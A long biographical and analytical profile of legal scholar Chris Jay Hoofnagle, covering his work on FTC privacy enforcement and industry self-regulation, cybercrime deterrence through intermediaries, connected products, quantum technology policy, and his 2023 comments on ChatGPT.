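# Chris Jay Hoofnagle on technology law, privacy regulation and AI

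## The Federal Trade Commission and the case against self-regulation, 2000 to 2016

Chris Jay Hoofnagle is an American legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, known mainly for his work on consumer privacy and on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. In the early 2000s he was senior counsel and director of the West Coast office at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, according to the Ponemon Institute's *Chris Jay Hoofnagle*. He has been on Berkeley's full-time faculty since 2006, and he founded the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, an annual meeting for the field, with the law professor Daniel Solove. Outside the university, he is of counsel (a lawyer attached to a firm without being a partner) at Gunderson Dettmer, where he advises start-ups and venture capitalists on privacy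 and security. King's College London's *Chris Hoofnagle* says he also serves "on boards" for Constella Intelligence, which sells security services built partly on breached identity records, and for the data-analysis company Palantir. Neither post appears to be a corporate directorship. Gunderson Dettmer's *Chris J. Hoofnagle* lists him as a member of Palantir's Council on Privacy and Civil Liberties, Constella Intelligence does not include him in its list of board members, and a business directory, The Org's *Chris Hoofnagle*, lists him as an advisory board member at both. The American Law Institute's *Professor Chris Jay Hoofnagle*, which is recent enough to include his 2024 textbook, describes all three roles in the present tense.

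Hoofnagle's first major subject was self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules in place of law. From the mid-1990s, the FTC mostly preferred self-regulation to new legislation on internet privacy. Hoofnagle spent the next decade and a half arguing that this was a mistake and that the agency already had better tools.

### How the FTC polices privacy

In 2016 the United States had no general privacy statute for private business. Congress had passed laws for particular sectors, such as credit reporting and children's websites. Everything else fell under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

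Deception and unfairness have separate tests. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. Under a test that has been in the statute since 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can therefore bring an unfairness case against a company that made no promises to consumers.

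Staff attorneys start most cases. In a 2016 interview with Solove, Hoofnagle said that the staff decide which practices to investigate and which cases to bring, while the commissioners' power is mostly a veto. The staff can compel documents and testimony with a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. An economist from the agency's Bureau of Economics evaluates every privacy matter and recommends remedies. The staff may then drop the investigation, which Hoofnagle thought more likely if the company understood the problem and was already compensating the people affected. Otherwise they usually negotiate a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding duties, often for 20 years, without a trial. The commissioners vote on the order and take public comment before making it final. A company that refuses to settle faces litigation, and Hoofnagle warned that even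 billionaires who fight the agency lose in the end.

In 2016 the FTC could not fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It could seek civil penalties from a company that broke an existing order or violated certain rules and statutes, and it could ask a federal court to order refunds, an option the Supreme Court eliminated in 2021. It almost never sought money in privacy cases. Hoofnagle (2018), in *The Federal Trade Commission's Inner Privacy Struggle*, traced this partly to the agency's economists. If a seller promises an 18-karat trinket and delivers a 10-karat one, the injury is the difference between their market prices. But if a free website shows a user's friends list to strangers, there is no price difference to measure, the service keeps changing, and users differ in how much they mind. The economists tend to regard such injuries as speculative, and the agency's lawyers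 prefer to settle.

Writing general rules was also difficult. Most federal agencies can publish a proposal, take comments and issue a rule. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 requires the FTC to also hold hearings at which opponents may cross-examine witnesses, and a later amendment requires it to show that the practice it wants to regulate is widespread. The agency therefore made privacy policy through individual settlements.

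A 2009 settlement with the retailer Sears, which Hoofnagle chose as the most important privacy case, illustrates the steps. Sears offered visitors to its websites $10 to join an online "community" and install software that would track their "online browsing". According to the FTC's complaint, the software also recorded secure sessions on other companies' sites, including bank statements and prescription records. Sears had disclosed this, but deep in a long licence agreement that customers clicked to accept. The FTC asked what a reasonable person would have understood from "online browsing", and whether the full extent of the monitoring would have mattered to someone deciding whether to install the program. It found deception on both points, so it did not need to apply the unfairness test. Sears paid no fine, but agreed to destroy the data and to describe any future tracking prominently and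 outside the licence agreement. Hoofnagle thought customers suing on their own would have lost, because the courts would have held them to the agreement.

A consent order is only as strong as its wording, though. Google accepted one in 2011 over Buzz, a social network it had attached to Gmail, and promised a "comprehensive privacy program" that would be "reasonably designed" to address risks. *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy (2016)*, a long review by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, describes Hoofnagle's worry that a court will hold a company in contempt only on clear and convincing evidence that it broke an express and unequivocal command, and that a company can substantially comply with such a vague duty while doing little to protect anyone. Google's $22.5 million payment in 2012 for violating the order fits this worry, because the charge was that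 Google had made a specific false statement to users of Apple's Safari browser, not that its privacy program was inadequate.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the firms outside it

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 gives people rights they can use without waiting for the FTC. It covers companies that compile reports on individuals for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing. Anyone who turns a person down because of such a report must notify them and name the company that supplied it. The person may then see the file and dispute errors, and the reporting company must investigate, generally within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever it cannot verify. The notice has to come first because an applicant who doesn't know she was refused a flat over a report has no reason to ask for the file. Errors are common enough to justify the process. An FTC study that Hoofnagle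 cites found material errors in the files of 13 percent of consumers.

Hoofnagle regards the act as a bargain in which credit bureaus get immunity from some lawsuits, including negligence claims, and in return must let people see and correct their records. He argues that if the bureaus persuaded a court that those duties violate the First Amendment, they should lose the immunity too. He also doubts that the American system is the only workable one. US bureaus record nearly every payment, whereas France and Australia kept records only of non-payment and still had modern credit markets.

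The act's weak point is its boundary, which depends on what a report is for and who compiles it. In *Can Privacy Self-Regulation Work for Consumers?*, Hoofnagle (2011) argued that America's sector-by-sector privacy law had created a culture in which businesses build their systems just outside a legal regime while using the same data, and sometimes sell that data to the customers the regime had in view. His example was the commercial data broker, which sells information much like a credit report to the usual buyers of credit reports, for purposes close to credit reporting. The person described then has none of the three rights. Hoofnagle based this argument on one industry and did not count how many firms behaved this way. The FTC could still police the boundary. In 2012 it applied the FCRA to Spokeo, a people-search company that had marketed its profiles to employers, and obtained $800,000.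 But Hoofnagle told Solove in 2016 that data brokers were still the agency's biggest failure, because it could not easily say what harm they did in the marketplace, a problem that also troubled its economists.

### The record of self-regulation

EPIC published Hoofnagle's fullest attack on voluntary codes, *Privacy Self Regulation: A Decade of Disappointment*, in 2005. It begins by comparing an industry scheme and a government scheme for opting out of telephone sales calls. The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, ran the Telephone Preference Service, an opt-out list that bound only the association's members. People could join free by letter or pay a fee by credit card to join online. After 17 years, the list had 4.8 million enrolments. The FTC's Do-Not-Call Registry was free to join by telephone or online and covered far more telemarketers. It gained 10 million numbers on its first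 day and had more than 80 million by early 2005.

This is a good comparison by the standards of privacy policy, since the purpose and the public were the same and the design differed. It applies less well to the internet than Hoofnagle suggested. People know when a telemarketer has called them, but in a survey he quotes, 56 percent could not identify a cookie, the small file a website uses to recognise a returning browser.

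For evidence about the internet, Hoofnagle relied on the FTC's own findings. The agency had endorsed five principles: notice, choice, access, security and accountability. In 1998 it surveyed 1,400 websites and found that 92 percent of the commercial ones collected personal information, 14 percent posted any privacy notice and 2 percent had a comprehensive policy. Websites then quickly adopted notices but were slower to adopt the other four principles. In 2000 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for legislation. A year later a new chairman, Timothy Muris, decided to focus on enforcing existing law.

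Two industry codes take up much of the report. Online advertisers formed the Network Advertising Initiative in 1999, soon after the FTC began investigating the advertising company DoubleClick's plan to link its anonymous browsing records to named shopping profiles. The initiative's code let members share data with each other without limit for advertising. The opt-out relied on a cookie, so people who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also erased their opt-out. By 2005 two members remained in the initiative. Data brokers had their own code, the Individual Reference Services Group principles, which allowed unrestricted sale of non-public information to "qualified subscribers", which in practice meant anyone with an account.

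Hoofnagle concluded that the codes had served their purpose of keeping Congress from acting. The timing of the industry groups' decline supports him. The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2011) record that the data brokers' group shut down in 2001, citing a new law that did not cover its members, and that the advertisers' group had shrunk to two members by 2003, once the FTC had lost interest in regulating. The Forum is an advocacy group like EPIC, but dates and membership counts are easy to check. His claim that practices "steadily worsened" is more open to challenge. A 2001 survey by the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank, found that commercial sites were collecting less information than a year earlier and that fewer used third-party cookies.

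By 2011 Hoofnagle was also questioning companies' good faith. *Perspective*, his essay for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), described companies using technical means to undo their customers' choices. Some sites used Flash cookies, a lesser-known kind of tracking file, to recreate ordinary cookies that users had deleted. Thousands of sites posted invalid privacy codes that tricked Microsoft's browser into accepting cookies it would otherwise have blocked. Shops in California, where the law barred them from asking card customers for personal information at the till, asked for a zip code and used a database to find the home address. He asked how an industry could regulate itself when it rejected the value it was supposed to protect. The examples come from different trades, and a self-regulatory code with real sanctions might have caught some of the firms, but none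 of the codes he had studied had such sanctions.

### What consumers want

The law professor Eric Goldman objected to Hoofnagle's 2005 report as soon as it appeared. Hoofnagle had written that the public was "anesthetized" to online data collection. Goldman (2005), in *EPIC Report on Privacy Self-Regulation*, offered the simpler explanation that consumers may care less about privacy than privacy advocates do, since they tell pollsters they want it but then hand over their data for a discount.

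Hoofnagle responded with better surveys. In 2009 he worked with Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania and three other researchers to survey 1,000 adult American internet users by landline and mobile phone. Asked whether they wanted websites to show them advertisements tailored to their interests, 66 percent said no. In his *Comments of Chris Jay Hoofnagle on A Preliminary FTC Staff Report* (2011), he cited a Gallup poll in which 67 percent said that advertisers should not be allowed to match ads to the websites people had visited. The first question was about what people wanted and the second about what advertisers should be allowed to do, so it is partly a coincidence that the figures are so close. Gallup also asked about the trade-off that Goldman had in mind, and only 35 percent thought that free access was worth the loss of privacy.

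These findings still come from surveys of a kind that the FTC's economists dismissed because questionnaires present the trade-offs in privacy choices badly. Hoofnagle also had evidence about the people whom pollsters classed as relaxed about privacy. Alan Westin, whose surveys shaped the Washington debate, sorted Americans into privacy "fundamentalists", the "unconcerned" and "pragmatists", the default group for anyone who fitted neither of the others. In Westin's own 2004 poll, 46 percent of the unconcerned had taken at least four of seven listed steps to protect their privacy. When Hoofnagle and Jennifer King quizzed Californians on their privacy rights in ordinary shopping, the fundamentalists did better than the other two groups on eight of nine questions. This evidence suggests that some apparent indifference is a mistaken belief that the law already protects people. That weakens Goldman's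 explanation but doesn't refute it, because people who care more about privacy may also know the rules better.

### The 2016 book

*Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy* (Cambridge University Press, February 2016) sets the dispute over self-regulation within a history of the agency. Its thesis is that privacy enforcement grew out of false-advertising enforcement and makes little sense without it. Hoofnagle (2016) writes in *Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy (Introduction and Excerpt)* that the FTC's first reported case concerned a company that treated cotton to pass for silk. Its first privacy case concerned an information broker that tricked people into revealing personal details so that debt collectors could find them.

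The FTC's advertising cases are relevant to privacy both as precedent and because the harms are similar. An advertisement or a privacy violation can harm many people slightly, and few of them could prove a loss in court. The FTC could act anyway, because Congress had freed it from the common-law requirement of a specific injury to an identifiable person. Hoofnagle considers this the agency's great strength. He also finds that when the agency moves into a new field, it starts with deception and turns to unfairness once sellers' methods become too subtle to call false. A company whose fine print reserves the right to do anything has not lied, so he expected the FTC to rely increasingly on unfairness in privacy cases.

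In the history, Hoofnagle also sees more use for self-regulation than he did in the 2005 report. Privacy advocates may find a new industry code "galling and empty", he writes, but from the Commission's side the industry "has just rested its foot in a trap." Once a company publicly adopts a code, breaking it is deceptive, so the FTC can enforce a rule it had no power to write. The code also avoids First Amendment challenges and can serve as evidence of reasonable conduct when the agency pursues an outlier for unfairness.

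A trap of this kind holds a company only to what it promised, so a code that promises only notice leaves the company free to track people as it likes. In the 2011 essay, Hoofnagle wrote that where self-regulation succeeds in other fields, the bodies that set the standards believe in the public interest behind them, whereas a code that the European industry had just proposed for behavioural advertising did not even mention privacy as a goal. Such belief is hard to verify from outside, but Campbell (2014), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Online Privacy*, listed conditions that are easier to observe, including the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate and the existence of measurable standards. She drew on her study of broadcasting, children's advertising, films and other media. The condition about incentives fits the history of the Network Advertising Initiative, which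 had only two members left once the FTC's interest in regulating had faded.

Most of the reforms in the book concern how the FTC uses its existing powers. Hoofnagle wants the agency to reject any rule limiting it to financial injury and to count affronts to dignity, such as spying on people in their homes, as harm. He also wants it to treat some changes that companies make after customers sign up as unfair. His example of an "information-age bait and switch" is Facebook, which attracted members with one set of privacy settings and loosened them when leaving had become hard. He would extend to adults the parts of the children's privacy law that do not depend on consent, such as limits on how much data a service may collect and how long it may keep the data. He would leave differential pricing to competition policy because he considers it a problem of market power.

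He also wants the economists to look for prices where they had assumed there were none. They could compare how free consumer services and paid business services handle data and treat the difference as a measure of value, or they could survey people. In one lawsuit over the sale of drivers' records, marketers were paying about one cent a record, yet 60 percent of those polled said they would not let their name and address be sold in exchange for $50 off their licence fee. People give up no money when they refuse a hypothetical discount, so the poll probably overstates how much they value the information. But the gap is so large that the market price looks like a poor guide to what the information is worth to the person it describes.

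### The reviews and the case for self-regulation

Reviewers liked the book. *Dee Pridgen's Review of Chris Hoofnagle's Federal Trade Commission* called it authoritative and agreed that the agency needed strengthening. Pridgen also observed that the FTC's consent orders had grown into a "common law" of consumer privacy, especially in data security, and that companies read them as a code of best practice. Solove, who was close to Hoofnagle as co-founder of the scholars' conference, thought there was no better resource on the subject. Mantelero, in *Book review. Federal Trade Commission. Privacy Law and Policy*, found it a valuable guide for European readers to the political forces that had shaped the agency's powers. The IAPP reviewer's one reservation was that Hoofnagle sometimes mentions things well before explaining them.

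Tushnet was more critical. Hoofnagle compares privacy to car safety, which manufacturers said drivers did not care about until seat belts became an option and proved very popular. He wanted the FTC's economists to help create a "seat belt" for internet commerce. Tushnet doubted that this would work because, by Hoofnagle's own account, people have great difficulty understanding their privacy options, and choices they don't understand will not reveal whether they want privacy. She also wanted more on how his proposals would survive the First Amendment. Both points are fair, and the first is awkward for Hoofnagle because the seat belt requires consumers to understand options that, in his criticism of privacy notices, he says confuse them.

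The reviewers mostly shared Hoofnagle's starting point, but defenders of self-regulation did not. The FTC had told Congress in 1999 that self-regulation was the "least intrusive and most efficient" approach, given how fast the technology was changing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the example of kosher food labels, where competing private standards serve buyers who want different things. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Self-Regulation* added that goals in a market evolve, and that a code which has to meet a regulator's fixed targets is not really self-regulation. Hoofnagle's account of the children's privacy law gives this argument some support. Because interactive features triggered legal duties, he writes, designers built one-way services that resembled television, and children learned to lie about their age to get into the better ones. The kosher comparison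 is less persuasive, because a shopper can see the label and choose another product, while someone whose data passes to a broker usually has no dealings with the broker and nothing to compare.

Neither side had much data on cost. Lenard (2012), writing about a proposed Do-Not-Track mechanism for browsers, objected that after years of hearings nobody had shown that privacy regulation benefits consumers, let alone by more than it costs. A year earlier, Hoofnagle had complained to the FTC that calls for more research had become a way to delay. He asked the agency to adopt simple benchmarks, such as how many tracking files popular websites set and whether users can block them, and noted that another advocate, Beth Givens, had proposed this in 1995. Independent figures on the codes came only as his book appeared. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Understanding Privacy Policies*, examined 261 privacy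 policies in seven markets and found that the average one complied with 39 percent of the guidelines the FTC had issued in 2012. That figure covers only the written policies, and companies' actual handling of data could have been better or worse.

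## Cybersecurity, connected products and quantum technology, 2017 to 2024

The companies in Hoofnagle's 2016 book had American offices and lawyers, so the FTC could make them negotiate. He then turned to sellers of counterfeit goods, fake medicines and computer attacks who work abroad under false names, where regulators and courts cannot easily reach them. He wrote *Deterring Cybercrime: Focus on Intermediaries* (2017) with Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, and Aniket Kesari, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Kesari reprinted the article as a chapter of his 2020 dissertation, *Essays on U.S. Data Protection Law & Policy*.

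### Cutting off cybercriminals' suppliers

The threat of punishment deters people only if they think the authorities might catch them. Offenders abroad run so little risk of this that even long sentences do little to deter them. The article describes another approach, deterrence by denial, which takes away the profit. It can work because online crime for money depends on suppliers, as other businesses do. A seller of fake handbags needs a web address, a host, a way to take card payments and a delivery firm, and many of these suppliers are legitimate companies within reach of American courts. Sometimes very few companies supply a service. Levchenko and colleagues, whom the article cites, found that three banks processed the payments for 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam they studied.

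The main legal tool is Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge order someone to stop an activity before trial. A brand owner collects screenshots of the offending sites and lists their domain names. It then asks a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, often under seal and without telling the defendants, arguing that they would move their business if they knew. It must show that it faces immediate and irreparable harm, and it posts a bond to compensate anyone it wrongly restrains. The judge usually rules in about a week.

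The brand owner then serves the order on the suppliers. Domain registrars disable the addresses or transfer them to the brand owner, hosts stop serving the sites, and payment companies freeze the accounts. Within about a month the judge extends the order until trial. The defendants receive a summons only after that, often by email and through a notice on their seized websites. If nobody answers, the brand owner wins by default and keeps the domains.

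Luxottica, which owns many eyewear brands, used this procedure in August 2016 to sue 478 defendants over 1,024 domains and 52 online shops. It obtained a restraining order nine days later. None of the defendants answered, and about two months after filing, Luxottica won the domains, the defendants' PayPal accounts and $200,000 from each defendant, or up to $95 million in theory. Luxottica had made no test purchases. An in-house investigator had inferred that the sites were infringing because they charged low prices, shipped to the United States and were not on the company's list of approved sellers.

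The procedure also works against botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In 2011 the US government obtained an order against Coreflood, a botnet that had infected more than two million machines at its peak. A nonprofit, the Internet Systems Consortium, replaced the servers that sent the machines their instructions, and Microsoft issued an update that removed the malicious software.

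Payment companies can act against a merchant without going to court. Visa told Congress in 2011 that it responds to a complaint by making a test purchase to identify the payment company that signed up the merchant. That company has five business days to investigate and report, and then tells the merchant to comply or lose its account.

The article treats cutting off payments as more effective than seizing domain names, because a few companies dominate payments, while a seller who loses one domain can register another. Wang and colleagues found that domain seizures did not significantly reduce the number of counterfeit luxury shops in search results. But when PayPal cut off services that attack websites for a fee, McCoy and other researchers found that the supply of such services fell almost at once, though only briefly. One service that took only Bitcoin turned 2 percent of its users into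 paying subscribers, compared with 15 and 23 percent at two rivals that took PayPal. Three services are a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways.

Hoofnagle and his co-authors concluded that pressure on intermediaries was unlikely to push criminals into using cryptocurrency, because ordinary shoppers found cryptocurrency too difficult to use. That is plausible for shops but not for extortion, where victims have to pay in whatever form the criminal demands. *The Internet's Continuous Crime Problem*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, emphasizes domain names more, since somebody must register one before a phishing site can open. A check at registration could prevent a fraud, whereas a payment company can usually act only once money is moving.

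The obvious objection is that the accused lose their website and income before they can respond. The law professor Annemarie Bridy argued that seizing domains without notice violates the First and Fifth Amendments, and her argument is strongest for sites that also have lawful uses. Mistakes do happen. Under a separate seizure law, the US government held the domain of Dajaz1, a hip-hop review site, for more than a year and then returned it without producing adequate evidence. A Microsoft order against a botnet accidentally took down many legitimate sites that used the same address service. *Precis for Platform Law* (Kesari, Maya and colleagues, 2017), an early summary of the project that Hoofnagle co-wrote, added that intermediaries under pressure might demand identity documents from ordinary users.

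Hoofnagle and his co-authors accepted most of this but rejected Bridy's remedy, which would require proof that a supplier had agreed to help the infringer. They thought this requirement would leave Rule 65 "toothless" and pointed instead to the bond and the judge's supervision as checks on abuse. Neither offered much protection in the Luxottica case. The bond was $10,000, or about $21 per defendant, which would not compensate a lawful shop for losing its website, and a judge who hears only one side has little chance of spotting an error. Hoofnagle and his co-authors ended the article by asking for "appropriate humility" and proposed no new procedure.

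### Products that stay tied to the seller

A manufacturer can have similar power over its own customers without going to court. Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski (2019), in *The Tethered Economy*, examined products that need a continuing connection to the seller, such as smart speakers and smart locks. After the sale, the seller can change the product, collect data through it or switch it off, so it can enforce its terms automatically where it once had to sue. The paper compares the buyers to customers captive in an amusement park. Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020) lists remedies that Aaron Perzanowski, a law professor there, drew from the work: a right to repair and repurpose the device, disclosure of how long it should last, a switch that lets the owner cut the connection, and a guarantee that sellers will not threaten to expose users' private activities.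 Consumer groups later made similar proposals. According to the law firm Debevoise (2024), they asked the FTC to make companies disclose a minimum support period and keep a product's core functions working after updates end. Their letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), gives the example of iKamand, a $250 temperature controller for a barbecue smoker that stopped working just before 4 July 2023, after another company had bought its maker. The rule about core functions would have kept the iKamand working, while disclosure would only have helped people choose a product. Consumer Reports' *The Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Law* (2025) proposed legislation on disclosure, partly because attackers recruit unsupported devices into botnets.

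### Law and Policy for the Quantum Age

In June 2019 Hoofnagle was writing a law review article on quantum computing when he happened to sit next to Simson Garfinkel, a digital forensics specialist he had known for almost 20 years, on a flight from Israel to New York. In *Chris Hoofnagle and Simson Garfinkel—Law and Policy for the Quantum Age*, Garfinkel recalls that he marked up the draft "and before I knew it, I was his co-author." *Law and Policy for the Quantum Age* (Hoofnagle and Garfinkel, 2021) is for lawyers and policymakers with no more than a high school science education. It covers three technologies that exploit the behaviour of very small things, such as atoms, electrons and particles of light. The free online edition appeared in November 2021 and the printed book in January 2022.

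Quantum sensors detect tiny changes in gravity, magnetism or motion by measuring how particles respond to them. In *Quantum Technologies and Possible Futures* (2021), the book's chapter on scenarios, Hoofnagle and Garfinkel imagine satellites that detect heavy weapons under a roof by their gravity, a line of underwater sensors that detects passing submarines, and navigation equipment that still works when an enemy jams GPS. Submarine detection could have the gravest consequences, because nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines to strike back after an attack.

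Quantum communication mostly means quantum key distribution, in which two parties use particles of light to agree on a secret key. Measuring the particles disturbs them, so an eavesdropper leaves traces. The signal degrades in optical fibre, and today's repeaters give eavesdroppers a place to listen, so long distances require satellites such as China's Micius. Hoofnagle and Garfinkel expected quantum communication to be used only selectively and most people to be content with post-quantum encryption, new codes that run on ordinary computers and that no known quantum method can break.

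Quantum computing uses qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. A quantum program must make the wrong answers cancel out, a step omitted from the common claim that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems, including factoring, on which RSA encryption depends. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages encrypted with that key.

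Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, finds a number's prime factors through a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of that is 2, and 7 to the power of 2 is 49. Its neighbors, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. When the number has hundreds of digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the length of the pattern in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could.

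Hoofnagle and Garfinkel expected sensing to be the first quantum technology to matter. Some quantum sensors date back to the 1950s, and engineers have to master small quantum systems before they can combine them into a large computer. In *The Quantum Age*, the book's conclusion, Hoofnagle (2021) argued that sensing could "shift relationships irrevocably" in the near term even if quantum computing disappointed. He and Garfinkel expected quantum simulators, which could help design drugs and materials, to arrive before quantum computers that could break codes.

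Garfinkel and Hoofnagle (2021), in *Q&A with Chris Jay Hoofnagle & Simson L. Garfinkel*, also thought sensing would pose the deepest challenge to civil liberties, because devices might see through walls and read people's thoughts. Reading thoughts without a person's cooperation seems a long way off. The brain's magnetic field is very faint and weakens quickly with distance, so the instruments that record it sit on or near the scalp.

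### Scenarios and policy

The book describes four possible futures for quantum technology. One government, probably the American or the Chinese, might get so far ahead that it could deny the technology to everyone else. Companies and governments might share it, at different levels of skill. They might share it but divide into Eastern and Western blocs. Or there might be a "quantum winter", in which the technology disappoints and investors leave, as they left AI in the 1970s and 1980s.

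Hoofnagle and Garfinkel thought that whether one government could dominate depended on whether quantum computing was a winner-take-all technology. It might be, because a country could use its first machine to study materials and build a better one. The country could keep its progress secret for years and then sell restricted access, which would discourage investors from funding a rival. It could also hold back other countries' sensors by refusing to launch their satellites, since only about a dozen nations had launched their own. Hoofnagle and Garfinkel still thought exclusive government control unlikely, because a rich private sector had strong incentives to sell the technology. Garfinkel later said that they expected a quantum winter "sometime soon", though in their earlier joint Q&A they had called it only "a very real possibility".

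*A Policy Landscape* (2021) mostly sets out options and leaves the detailed rules to others. It treats secrecy and strong export controls as tools for a country that wants to dominate, but expresses doubt that dominance would last, because the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear lead through espionage and its own science. It favors letting companies sell quantum sensors and computers, because this would probably create a market for medical and other civilian uses.

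They were firmer about privacy. They accepted that armies and intelligence agencies would use quantum sensing, but wanted to keep it from the police and private actors until the public had discussed and approved it. They feared that people would otherwise get used to the intrusion before having a say. This restriction would be hard to maintain, because police forces have acquired other equipment first developed for soldiers and spies, including devices that imitate mobile phone masts to locate a phone.

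They urged governments to adopt post-quantum digital signatures as soon as these became available. A digital signature shows a computer that an update or a website is genuine, so whoever can forge one can take over the machine. The danger had been clear since 2011, when intruders thought to be working for Iran broke into the Dutch security firm DigiNotar and issued more than 500 false certificates for services such as Gmail, which let them intercept Iranian users' messages.

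Hoofnagle returns in the book to his earlier criticism of self-regulation. He and Garfinkel expected companies to argue that quantum technology was too new to regulate, and they replied that such claims of novelty were often just ideological appeals against regulation. Their history of sensing supports this reply, but the reply is weaker for large quantum computers, which nobody had yet built.

Duke and Meils (2024), in *Are We Ready for the Quantum Age?*, borrow the book's phrase "brain wiretapping" and its warnings about sensing. They go further than the book by predicting that quantum computers will make AI surveillance far more powerful by analysing vast amounts of data. Hoofnagle and Garfinkel named machine learning, software that draws statistical patterns from data, as one of the two areas where quantum computing would have its greatest impact, but wrote that scientists did not agree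 on whether quantum computers would speed up its training. They added that many proposed methods needed a quantum memory that nobody knew how to build. They discussed the policy consequences of all-powerful machine learning as a hypothetical.

### The codebreaking forecast

The other area was codebreaking, where the mathematics is much better understood. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break RSA and similar public-key methods, but not all encryption. Most systems encrypt the content of messages and hard drives with AES, which doesn't rely on factoring, so Shor's algorithm doesn't apply. The best known quantum attack on AES, Grover's algorithm, cuts a search of 2^128 possible keys to about 2^64 steps. That might be enough to break AES with a 128-bit key, but a 256-bit key would still take 2^128 steps, which would take a billion computers, each performing a billion steps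 a second, nearly 11 trillion years.

An attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted message and enough time on the quantum computer. Hoofnagle and Garfinkel therefore worried most about messages that intelligence agencies had been recording since 1995. They told readers of the Q&A that their codes were "probably safe for a long time", that a codebreaking computer was "many, many years away" and that it would crack only one message at a time. The last claim is too reassuring. As the book explains, a sender can protect each message's key with the recipient's public key, so anyone who breaks that public key can read every message sent that way. The claim holds for newer systems that create a fresh key for every session.

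Their forecast on timing has held so far, but a codebreaking quantum computer now looks easier to build than it did in 2021. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå (2019) estimated what breaking a common key size would require in *How to Factor 2048 Bit RSA Integers in 8 Hours Using 20 Million Noisy Qubits*. Gidney (2025), in *How to Factor 2048 Bit RSA Integers with Less than a Million Noisy Qubits*, reduced the number of qubits about twentyfold but increased the running time to up to a week. He assumed the same quality of hardware as in 2019 and achieved the reduction through better algorithms and error correction.

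A million qubits is still far more than the 53 in one of the IBM machines the book mentions. But most of this change happened outside the hardware, so Hoofnagle and Garfinkel's suggestion that an attacker might have to keep a message for decades is a poor basis for planning. Duke and Meils report that the US government aims to move its systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035.

Ordinary computers can also factor RSA numbers if the numbers are short enough. In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, with open-source software on conventional processors.

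This method is far from able to break 2048-bit keys, which take about four billion times as much work to break as 1024-bit keys, according to the security ratings of the US standards agency NIST. But cryptographers have long warned that a well-funded attacker could break 1024-bit keys, which websites commonly used until about 2013. Some of the recorded messages that worried Hoofnagle and Garfinkel may therefore become readable without a quantum computer.

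### Cybersecurity in Context

Hoofnagle, a former director of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also teaches the subject. King's College London lists "cybersecurity in context" among the subjects he teaches, along with torts and computer programming for lawyers. In 2024 he and Golden G. Richard III published a textbook, *Cybersecurity in Context: Technology, Policy, and Law*. Berkeley Law (2024), his employer, calls it the first introduction to the full range of cybersecurity problems and solutions that students in any discipline can follow. The book treats security as both a social and a technical subject, and includes practical exercises that students do on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run inside their own.

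## Consumer protection lessons applied to AI, 2023 to 2026

Most of what Hoofnagle has said publicly about AI comes from an hour-long interview about ChatGPT. He recorded it for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s podcast on 9 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. He raised the same concerns as in his privacy work, especially what a company stands to lose when its system treats someone badly.

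### The 2023 interview

Hoofnagle avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because people use it for everything from a calculator to Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android who outperforms humans at every task. He preferred "machine learning" because it makes clear that the software works by statistics and that those statistics need a source.

ChatGPT's training data came largely from internet text, which Hoofnagle thought gave too much weight to people who write with certainty. A language model learns which words are likely to follow others. He argued that someone who believes the American Civil War was about states' rights tends to say so flatly, while a historian who emphasises the economics of slavery adds qualifications, so the flat claim influences the model more. He expected the best models to come from higher-quality text, much of which is in copyrighted books. His account is plausible,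 but he gave no measurements. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can offset what is common in the original text.

Asked how to make companies act responsibly, Hoofnagle first pointed to their concern for their brands. He said Microsoft and Google would work hard to prevent misuse of a public chatbot because an embarrassing answer would damage their reputations. He worried more about software that filters job applicants. A rejected applicant doesn't know why she got no interview, and even if the reason came out, it might not hurt the employer's brand.

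This argument works better for offensive answers than for false ones. Hoofnagle also said that ChatGPT sounds authoritative when it is wrong, and that only about 14 percent of the public can weigh conflicting information from different sources. If so, many users will never notice the errors that are supposed to damage the brand.

He also expected outsiders to try to influence the answers. Companies would want a chatbot to recommend their products, and dictators would want it to describe them kindly. He said ChatGPT would have to be "like a public trust", comparable to a library, to be reliable, and that this would take a lot of investment and work. He did not say who should own or pay for it.

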